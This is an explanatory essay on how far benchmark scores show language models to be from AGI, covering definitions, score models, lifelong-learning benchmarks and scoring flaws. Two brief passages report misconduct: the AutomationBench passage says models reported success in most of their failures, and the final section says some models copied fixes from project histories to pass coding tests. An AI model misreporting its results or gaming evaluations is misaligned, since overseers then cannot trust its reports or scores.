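# Benchmark scores as evidence of how far language models are from artificial general intelligence

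## What a claim about distance from AGI asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the range and level of human abilities. There is no agreed test for it, so researchers, companies and journalists argue from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. A distance claim is a conclusion drawn from these scores about how far a model is from AGI, expressed in points, missing abilities or years.

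Two such claims, made thirteen months apart, concern models from OpenAI. Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, tested GPT-5 and other models on StuLife, a simulation of a student's time at university. GPT-5 scored highest, with 17.9 points out of 100, and they took this to reveal "a vast gap toward AGI". On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested to reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. This was his personal view, and Business Standard points out that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Press reports set his remark beside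 a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that a model has to work out without instructions.

The two scores come from different tests of different abilities, and a point on one has no fixed equivalent on the other. The 82-point difference between them therefore doesn't measure how far AI progressed in a year.

### Models, scaffolds and human baselines

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by continuing the text. In a single call, it can process only the text that fits in its context window. It loses anything outside that window unless other software has stored it. This software, called the scaffold or, in some sources, the harness, writes the prompts, keeps notes, lets the model search the web or run code, and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends.

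A model's distance from AGI is ambiguous, since "model" could mean the bare model or the model with its scaffold. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favor testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because results for a bare model would not represent what people use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

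A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks as the AI. Burnell and colleagues want a large sample of people tested under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They propose sampling adults who represent the wider population and have at least an upper secondary education, because many of the abilities being tested mature only in adulthood and with schooling.

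ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* gives the average human tester's score as 48%. Both figures can be true if at least some people can solve each environment but the typical person struggles with many of them. A model that scores 60% is therefore above human level if the baseline is the average tester, but well below it if the baseline is 100%.

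### Four definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, to describe systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. People have since proposed many definitions, and most of the argument about benchmarks relies on four of them.

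OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, though Business Standard still judged Brockman's remark by the charter's definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, which an AI has to equal or surpass in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. ARC Prize requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace a single threshold with levels, each of which sets a standard of performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

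| Definition | What counts | People for comparison | What 100% would have to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work, done autonomously | "Humans", without further detail | The system beats people at all such work, which is more than the charter's "most" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tasks for ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | AGI, by stipulation |
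| ARC Prize | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Humans able to acquire the skill | No skill remains that people acquire more efficiently |
| Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks done at a given level | Adults who have the skill in question | The system reaches that level on every task, which is probably more than the level requires |

The charter doesn't specify a test. To score a system against it as a percentage, someone would have to list the kinds of valuable work, weight them and measure how well people do each. Morris and colleagues also object that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom can keep a capable system from realising its economic value. For Astra, the published scores closest to the charter's wording are probably those Business Standard lists for office and computer work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer,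 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step workflows. These scores are much lower than 99.9%, but they also don't show, on their own, whether Astra outperforms people.

Hendrycks and colleagues do have a test, or at least a specified collection of tasks, which they derive from a standard psychological model of human abilities. Their target is "human-level AI", not "economy-level AI", and it excludes physical skills. An AI could therefore score 100% and still fall short of the charter because it lacked specialised professional know-how. GPT-5 scored 57% on their scale, which left it 43 points short of 100. In the same year, it was 82.1 points short of 100 on StuLife.

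ARC Prize's definition of AGI is broader than what its benchmark tests. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire. ARC-AGI-3 covers exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning in abstract turn-based environments, and its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A score of 100% would mean that this edition can no longer measure a gap. ARC Prize expects that to happen and replaces its benchmarks as models improve. Business Standard reports that ARC Prize also said Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not.

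The DeepMind levels run from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues match "Competent AGI" to most earlier ideas of AGI. They expect a system will need to pass a very high share of tasks to reach a level, but probably not 100%, since people count as generally intelligent even though each of them fails at some things. They leave the exact share and the list of tasks open. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme grades performance finely but treats generality as either "narrow" or "general". They propose five degrees of generality instead.

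Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that definitions of AGI do not converge on the same systems. He describes the DeepMind, Hendrycks and ARC approaches as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition he applied, the claim could be confirmed only under the performance-based one. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more a demonstration than a finding. Still, as he points out, even the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

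### What a score depends on

The same kind of hidden detail sits inside the score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as an equation. Without the subscripts that he attaches to the score and to the error term, it reads

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

*Y* is the published score. The other symbols stand for what produced it:

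- *m* is the model.
- *b* is the benchmark and *v* its version. Publishers correct faulty tasks and swap in harder ones, so a name alone does not identify a test.
- *p* is the protocol: the prompts and the scaffold, including what the model may keep from one step to the next.
- *r* is the resource budget for the run, such as the number of tokens (pieces of text) or attempts. A fixed budget can understate a model, or change which of two models ranks higher.
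- *j* is the judge, meaning the scoring procedure. Where another language model does the grading, replacing it can change the marks for identical answers.
- *t* is the date of the observation.
- *θ* (theta) is the underlying ability. It may be several abilities, in which case no single number describes it.
- *h* is the rule by which that version of the benchmark turns ability into a score, given the protocol, budget and judge.
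- *ε* (epsilon) is the remaining error, for instance the luck of one run against another.

This equation shows what must stay fixed for two scores to be evidence of a difference in ability. Costa does not estimate it. When ARC Prize changed *p* by letting Astra keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, Astra's score rose by about 36 points at the same effort setting.

A distance claim is about *θ*, but only *Y* can be observed. How well *Y* represents *θ* is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of a system's memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, the score reflects its ability to search. Validity also suffers when the answers were in the training data, or when models fail a memory task because of the format of their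 replies. Costa recommends defining the ability beforehand and then looking for agreement between tests of different design.

### Three conclusions from a low score

People draw at least three conclusions from a low score: that the model is not yet AGI, that it lacks a particular ability, and that AGI is far off. People often state these in one sentence, though they need quite different amounts of evidence.

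Of the claims about distance from AGI, "not yet AGI" needs the least evidence. If AGI requires some ability, a system without it is not AGI, however well it does elsewhere. Morris and colleagues say that a system can be ruled out at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Burnell and colleagues, who divide human cognition into ten faculties, hold that lagging behind people in any one of them would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A single low score can therefore be enough, provided that the test is valid, people manage the tasks under the same conditions, and the definition of AGI requires the ability.

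The charter refers to "most" valuable work, so a system might satisfy it despite a serious weakness somewhere. The DeepMind paper is also somewhat in tension with itself, because it rules a system out for particular failures but sets the pass mark below 100%. The word "typically" seems to matter most here, since it makes a failure at something almost everyone can do count heavily, unlike a failure at an unusual task.

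To say that a model lacks a particular ability, one has to know why it failed. A long simulated task may call for memory, planning, careful reading and correctly formatted commands, and a model can fail at any of them. If the conditions were fair, failure for any of these reasons still supports "not yet AGI". Identifying the missing ability takes tests that isolate it, or an experiment that supplies the suspected missing part and checks whether the score recovers. Cai and colleagues blame poor long-term memory and a lack of initiative, and more generally "stateless architectures", meaning models that carry nothing over between calls. But if a scaffold with a good memory store recovered most of the lost points, the fault would lie in the setup around the model as much as in the model. A low score, such as 17.9 points, may also reflect an ability that is weak or unreliable rather than absent.

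The claim that "AGI is far off" requires all of this, plus knowledge of how hard the remaining gap is to close, which no single score provides. One missing component that an engineer might add in a month could account for 80 points, while the last five points could take a decade. The claim also requires knowing how many other abilities are missing and how fast each is improving. Cai and colleagues describe their result as a gap "toward AGI" in the abstract, and as a gap between current AI and "human-level autonomous learning" in the introduction. The introduction's wording is closer to what a test of learning can support.

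### Why a high score does not establish arrival

A system that lacks an ability necessary for AGI is not AGI, but a system that has it may still lack other necessary abilities. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as a check for AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the best scientists, as superhuman and narrow. Even a perfect score on protein structures would not be evidence that it is general.

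High scores would be sufficient evidence of AGI, or nearly so, if they covered a broad enough range of abilities. In the scheme of Burnell and colleagues, a system would have to beat the median person in all ten faculties before one could say that it matches the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample. They ask for further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, since no sample captures the full range of human ability. Astra's 99.9% is a score on a much narrower test. If the test is valid, anyone who cited low ARC-AGI-3 scores as a reason for saying "not yet AGI" has to give up that argument, but the other reasons have to be judged separately.

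### How far a score should move an opinion

Whether AGI is far off is a matter of degree, and so is how much evidence a score provides. The standard measure of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

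The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer gives even odds on whether a model is "far" from AGI (more than ten years of further development) or "near" (ten years or less). The model then scores low on a test of learning from experience. A far model would score low with probability 0.95 and a near one with probability 0.10, so a low score is 9.5 times as likely if the model is far. The probability of "far" rises from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90.

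If the test wipes the model's memory between tasks, a model far from AGI still scores low with probability 0.95, but a near one now does so with probability 0.80, because it cannot use what it has learned. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.2, and the probability of "far" rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The same low score is weaker evidence of distance here because a near model is more likely to get it too.

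The same reasoning applies to high scores. Suppose that on the test that doesn't measure memory, a model near AGI scores high with probability 0.90 and a model far from it with probability 0.05. A high score would then raise the probability that a model is near AGI from 50% to about 95%. But if the scaffold accounts for much of the score, or the tasks resemble the training data, a far model might score high with probability 0.60. The same high score would then raise the probability only to 60%.

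These probabilities have to come from the details of the test, such as what the protocol lets a model keep, what the scoring rewards, and how well people do under the same rules, and can't be read off a leaderboard. A low score on a second benchmark adds less evidence if that benchmark shares the first one's flaw, because multiplying the two ratios without adjustment would count the flaw twice. Costa found a similar problem in his own collection of evidence on AI progress, where 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single measurement programme and so could not count as 52 independent confirmations.

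## Whether other tests of learning from experience show the same gap

GPT-5 scored 17.9 points on StuLife, which simulates one university with one set of rules. If language models are bad at lifelong learning, meaning gaining knowledge and skill over a long series of tasks and using them later, then tests built differently should show the same weakness. Four such tests appeared between May 2025 and November 2026. They show weaknesses, but not always the same ones, and on some of them recent models that can keep notes improve a great deal with experience.

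### Measuring learning over a series of tasks

A common way to study lifelong learning is to give a system tasks in a fixed order and retest it on the earlier ones. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, a survey of the field, collect the usual measures. They write $J_{t,i}$ for the score on task *i* after the system has worked through *t* tasks. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

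| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with no experience | – | 40 | 50 |
| After one task | 60 | – | – |
| After two tasks | 70 | 50 | – |
| After three tasks | 55 | 55 | 64 |

Average performance is the mean of the latest scores on all the tasks so far. In the example it is (55 + 55 + 64) / 3 = 58.

$$AP_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} J_{t,i}$$

Forward transfer measures how much earlier experience helps with a new task. It is the average difference between a system's score on each task when it reaches that task and $\tilde{J}_i$, the score of a system with no experience. In the example, forward transfer is ((50 − 40) + (64 − 50)) / 2 = 12.

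$$FWT_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=2}^{t} \left(J_{i,i} - \tilde{J}_i\right)$$

Backward transfer measures how learning later tasks changes performance on earlier ones. In the example, it is ((55 − 60) + (55 − 50)) / 2 = 0.

$$BWT_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left(J_{t,i} - J_{i,i}\right)$$

Forgetting is the average drop from the system's best score on each earlier task. In the example, forgetting is ((70 − 55) + (55 − 55)) / 2 = 7.5.

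$$FGT_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left(\max_{i \le j \le t} J_{j,i} - J_{t,i}\right)$$

The system forgot some of task 1 even though its backward transfer is zero. Its score on task 1 fell 15 points between the second and third tasks, but backward transfer leaves out the earlier rise to 70, and the improvement on task 2 offsets the rest of the loss.

### Low scores and flat learning curves

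A single final score doesn't show whether a model improved with practice. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports final scores and learning curves separately. The benchmark has 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. The rules are deliberately odd, so that general knowledge is of limited help. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. A model plays the five hardest games ten times each and the other 15 five times each. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed throughout.

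Li and colleagues convert scores to percentages of a reference score for each game. Their "learning gain" is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few. They use two attempts at each end of a five-attempt game and three at each end of a ten-attempt game. Suppose one player scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, while another scores 80 every time. The improving player averages 40 and has a gain of 55 − 25 = 30. The steady player averages 80 and has a gain of zero, which could mean that it learned nothing or that it had little left to learn.

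GPT-5 Mini, a small model, improved more with experience in the setup where it scored lower. With no memory between attempts, it had an average peak score of 48.7 and a gain of −0.1. In OpenCode, a scaffold that lets the model work with files and run commands, its peak was 34.0 and its gain was +9.2. Among the eleven models that Li and colleagues ran in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak (80.1), but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain (+25.2).

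### Whether kept experience helps

The most direct check is to run the same tasks with and without memory. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, May 2025) was an early version of this. Its roughly 1,400 tasks involve querying databases, running operating-system commands and searching networks of facts. They draw on a shared set of small skills, such as sorting results by a column, so solving one task can help with another. The researchers described the agents of the time as stateless and supplied memory by pasting the records of up to 64 recent successful tasks into the prompt.

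Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved 19% of database tasks with no records of past experience and 78% with 64. Some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, since a single record raised the score to 41% and format errors were a common failure. On operating-system tasks, it improved from 43% to 50% with 4 or 16 records, then fell to 42% with 32. On the fact networks, where records are much longer, the computer ran out of memory at 16 records. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 82% of database tasks with no records and between 71% and 77% with them. These open models are all far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but they show that more stored experience can make a model perform worse.

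The benefit is much clearer with recent models. On the Learn2Play games, Claude Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1 when it started each attempt from scratch and +11.4 when the prompt contained complete records of its earlier attempts. The gain was +21.3 in OpenCode.

The largest differences come from ReScopeBench, which Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran on 20 models in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*. It has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration, given in series of 16 to 32. Every task begins with a fresh conversation. In one run the agent keeps its notes, saved procedures and a searchable history from task to task, and in the other the test clears them each time. Without these records, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 25.86 out of 100. With them, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.50 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 81.12, the best result. This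 comparison is similar to forward transfer because it compares an experienced agent with an inexperienced one that uses the same model.

The figure of 25.86 may partly reflect the test's limits rather than the models. Huang and colleagues restrict how much an agent can look up so that it can't rediscover everything in every task. Astra's gap of about 52 points shows how much its notes help under those limits, and looser limits would probably shrink it. Notes alone also aren't enough, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved only from 0.51 to 0.89 with them.

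The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by the CLE Team, lacks such a comparison. It has 120 tasks, each a progression of five work assignments from one profession. In one task, the agent advises a chip team that uses an old processor design. It first works out which later bug fixes matter, then tests them, adapts them, checks their security and writes to customers about the remaining faults. Agents keep their notes and skills throughout the exam, but their weights are frozen. In the easier of two settings, an agent that fails an assignment is told which category of requirements it missed and may resubmit once.

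The best of 17 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels in that setting. But an agent has to pass a level to see the next one, and every level it never reaches counts as failed. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 attempted 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. To pass a level, it also had to meet all of that level's criteria, of which there were about 27 on average. Another language model applies the criteria, and it agreed with human graders on 96.86% of them. At that rate, if the errors were independent, more than half of all gradings would contain at least one. The errors probably cluster, though, and one more wrong mark makes no difference to a submission that fails anyway.

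The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge separately would require a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each task. Without that run, the 47.67% is a score on difficult professional work where memory might help, and it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to poor learning. The median gain of 5.3 percentage points from feedback and resubmission doesn't answer this either, because a second attempt would also help an agent with no long-term memory.

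### Comparison with human players

Of the four benchmarks, only Learn2Play Bench has human scores in its main results. Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game and paid extra for the highest scores. The peak scores of the best player in each game averaged 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code. The average participant reached 43.6 and had a learning gain of +10.4, compared with +27.1 for that agent.

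Li and colleagues report that top human players outperform the best agents. This is true, but they pick the best player separately for each game, so the top human score of 84.3 describes up to 20 different people. Every agent they list except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode had a higher peak score than the average participant, including Opus 5 with no memory between attempts. Some agents also wrote programs to work out hidden rules, but the students weren't allowed to use code.

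People may vary their play more than agents do. In games that stay the same between attempts, the similarity of consecutive action sequences was 0.54 for the top three players and 0.66 for Opus 5 with various memory methods. After a drop in score, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time and agents 22%. The human figure comes from only 39 drops, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with agents sticking to a strategy that works moderately well.

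### When the environment changes

In half of the Learn2Play games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared the learning slope, roughly the points gained per attempt, with the slope when nothing changes. Claude Sonnet 5's slope dropped from 4.90 to 2.23 with the changes, while Opus 5's dropped only from 4.10 to 3.51. Some agents had memorized successful actions without learning why they worked, and kept choosing the same menu position after the menu changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's slope fell by about half in OpenCode but not at all in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, so the drop isn't purely a limitation of the model.

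ReScopeBench goes further and makes some of the agent's knowledge false through 26 unannounced changes. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery policy stays the same, and a good agent would update the folder's location and keep the policy. After the first task that a change affected, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.63% of the necessary updates. This figure may understate the models' ability to learn, since one task may not reveal everything that has changed.

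Huang and colleagues therefore also follow 487 cases in which an agent's notes were right before the change. The share of replacement information in the notes rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth. Information that was still valid stayed between 88% and 91% correct. So these agents keep most of what they know but are slow to correct what has become wrong. However, GPT-6 Astra graded all the notes, including its own.

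### How much depends on the memory method

A model's result on any of these tests is also a result for its memory system. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, held the model fixed and changed the way it stores and retrieves past experience. They used ten existing sets of tasks, from household simulations to online shopping. These are their averages for GPT-4o-mini:

| Memory method | What it stores | Final average score | Backward transfer |
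|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 28.84 | – |
| AutoSkill | Skills drawn from successful attempts | 33.22 | −8.54 |
| Synapse | Records of past attempts | 39.18 | −7.04 |
| ExpeL | Lessons from trial and error | 41.85 | +3.10 |
| LifeMem | Records grouped by workflow, plus skills from each group | 44.13 | +5.66 |

Qiu and colleagues calculate backward transfer as a percentage of the earlier score, unlike the survey. In the three-task example above, their formula gives (−5/60 + 5/50) / 2, or about +0.8%, while the survey's gives zero.

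Two of the methods made the model worse at earlier tasks even though its weights never changed. Qiu and colleagues say this happens because the right record is harder to find as the store grows, and because irrelevant experience gets into the general lessons. Memory also lowered scores on web-browsing tasks, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48 with no memory and 33 or 34 with each of the four methods. Shuffling the tasks lowered LifeMem's score from 44.13 to 39.63.

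LifeMem is the paper's own method, the models are old, and much of the stored experience came from prepared records rather than the tested model's own attempts, so I wouldn't be surprised if the ranking came out differently elsewhere. The 11-point spread between memory methods, with the same model and tasks, is a more useful result than the ranking.

### Where learning can happen

A system built on a language model can store what it learns in three places: the model's weights, the context window, and files kept by the scaffold. Further training on new experience changes the weights, but it is expensive and can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since 1989. The context window holds earlier records only temporarily. To benefit from notes in files, the agent has to write down the right things, find them again and fit them into the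 context window.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers all of this with one definition:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *s* for everything the scaffold retains outside them, *e* for the new experience, and *U* for whatever procedure turns experience into a changed system. The subscript *n* counts the updates. When the weights are frozen, only *s* changes. The weights were frozen in all five experiments above, so everything they measured as learning happened in the context window or in files.

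People disagree about whether keeping notes counts as learning. One view is that notes are a workaround, because the model that reads them is exactly as capable as it was before, like a person who can't form new memories and relies on a diary. The zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term memory storage fits this view. The other view is that a system should be judged by what it can do after an experience that it couldn't do before, wherever the change is stored. The CLE Team's definition follows the second view, and so in practice do the other benchmarks, since they test the model together with its memory.

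These views lead to somewhat different predictions. If notes are only a workaround, their benefit should level off or reverse as they accumulate, they should help little with skills that are hard to put into words, and outdated notes should mislead the agent. If notes are a real form of learning, agents that have them should do better on new tasks as well as repeated ones, and better scaffolds should keep raising the learning gain without changes to the weights.

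The evidence is mixed on whether notes should count as learning. The jump from 25.86 to 77.50 on ReScopeBench supports counting them, and so does agents' continued improvement on Learn2Play games that changed between attempts. Opus 5's learning gain also rose from +11.4 to +27.1 when its scaffold changed from pasted records to Claude Code. The evidence against counting them is Llama's decline on operating-system tasks when it had too many records, the negative backward transfer in LifeMem, and the slow corrections on ReScopeBench. But these failures aren't specific to notes, since training can also cause forgetting. A proper test, which none of the five studies ran, would give a model the same experience once as training and once as notes, then compare the two on skills that are hard to describe in writing.

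Where a system stores its knowledge probably matters more for the claim that AGI is far off than for the claim that it hasn't been reached yet, because building a better note-taking scaffold is a much smaller project than finding a new way to train models.

### Which deficits recur

Models adapt slowly on two of these benchmarks: on Learn2Play Bench when the surface of a game changes, and on ReScopeBench when facts in an application go out of date. But these tests don't show a general inability to learn from experience, which is limited to models without a memory scaffold and weak models with one.

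Agents also draw overly broad lessons from little evidence. In a Learn2Play game about combining gems, an agent with Opus 5 tried one combination that failed, then added a rule to its own instructions against a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. Qiu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which skills extracted from a mixed pool of records are too vague to guide new tasks.

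Models sometimes fail even when they have the right information. In a game about assigning inn guests to rooms, Opus 5 correctly stated which placements were forbidden, but it filled the rooms one at a time and had no safe room left for the last guest. Huang and colleagues also found that agents failed some requests even though their notes contained everything they needed. These failures look more like planning problems than memory problems, so a perfect memory store wouldn't fix them.

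Other deficits are specific to particular tests. The 47.67% on the *Continual Learning Exam* depends heavily on its rule about unreached levels, and the failures from running out of computer memory in 2025 depend on the hardware and the length of the records. Cai and colleagues attributed part of GPT-5's StuLife result to a lack of initiative, which the other four benchmarks don't test because they always give the agent an explicit goal. It's also unclear whether people taking ReScopeBench would correct their notes any sooner than these agents do, since its main results include no human scores.

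## How task design and scoring rules lower or raise agentic scores

The *Continual Learning Exam* lowers its scores considerably by counting every level an agent never reaches as a failure. Scoring rules like this matter most on agentic benchmarks, where a model takes many actions with tools or in an environment before the result is graded. Benchmark designers have to decide how to score work that is mostly right, and the tasks are complicated enough that some turn out to be broken.

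### All-or-nothing scoring

Many agentic benchmarks give credit for a task only if everything is right at the end. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one. It then completes the task with probability

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time. An agent at 99% per step completes it about 61% of the time, and one at about 99.8% completes it 90% of the time. If the grader gave credit for each correct step instead of only for completed tasks, the three agents would score 98, 99 and 99.8.

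Agents can also notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage, the formula becomes

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right)^n$$

An agent that is 98% reliable and repairs half of its errors does as well as one that is 99% reliable and repairs none. If the first agent repairs nine out of ten errors, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Checking can therefore matter more than making fewer mistakes, although some mistakes, such as an email to the wrong customer, can't be undone.

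An agent has to detect an error before it can repair it. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested models on office workflows for the software company Zapier. The models often reported success when they had failed. Claude Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

### One model under two scoring rules

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read the company's instructions, find receipts in email and bank records, react to a message that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The benchmark checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, mostly with scripts. The binary score is the share of tasks with full credit, and the partial score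 is the average credit per task.

| Model | Binary score (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

Opus 4.8 scores 34 points higher when unfinished tasks earn partial credit than when only finished tasks count. The tasks it finished contribute 20.6 points to its partial-credit score, so it must have earned about 43% of the credit on the rest. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 with partial credit but five points behind it when only finished tasks count.

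Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, reported in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a partial score. The comparable figure is therefore 54.8%, not 20.6%, which makes the improvement about 18 points, not 52. Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI used a later version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access.

The announcement doesn't give a binary score for Astra. If Astra earned 43% of the credit on unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, it finished about 52% of tasks. If it earned 60%, it finished only about 32%.

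GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did worse on longer tasks, as the step formula predicts. They finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. However, the formula's assumption that errors are independent is clearly wrong. If Opus 4.8 had met each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 54.8%, it would have finished a task less than once in ten million attempts. It actually succeeded in a fifth of its attempts, so its errors are concentrated in particular tasks.

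XLANG Lab found that agents were good at individual actions, but lost track of constraints, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors. The length and complexity of the tasks also make a large difference to scores. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older OSWorld test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

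### Broken tasks

Flaws in a benchmark sometimes lower an agent's score. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 23 of these scores (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done what the task asked, and in seven the task or its environment was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

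The error rate ranged from 0 of 24 runs on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena. If an agent scores 40% but a tenth of the runs marked as failures actually succeeded, its score should be about 46%.

OpenAI found more serious problems in two popular coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In both, a model must change real software so that it passes tests the model can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 138 Verified tasks and found that 59.4% were flawed, including 35.5% with tests so narrow that they rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full set of 500.

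Verified also had the opposite problem, because models had seen some of its tasks in training. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

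Three of the four defects OpenAI describes make tasks harder. Some tests require details that are not in the instructions, some instructions leave out requirements, and some instructions mislead the model. The fourth makes tasks easier, because tests that check too little accept incomplete work.

In eight months, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones.

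A model can pass a flawed task by benefiting from weak tests, working out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or guessing the name that a strict test expects. It can also remember the original fix from training or look it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

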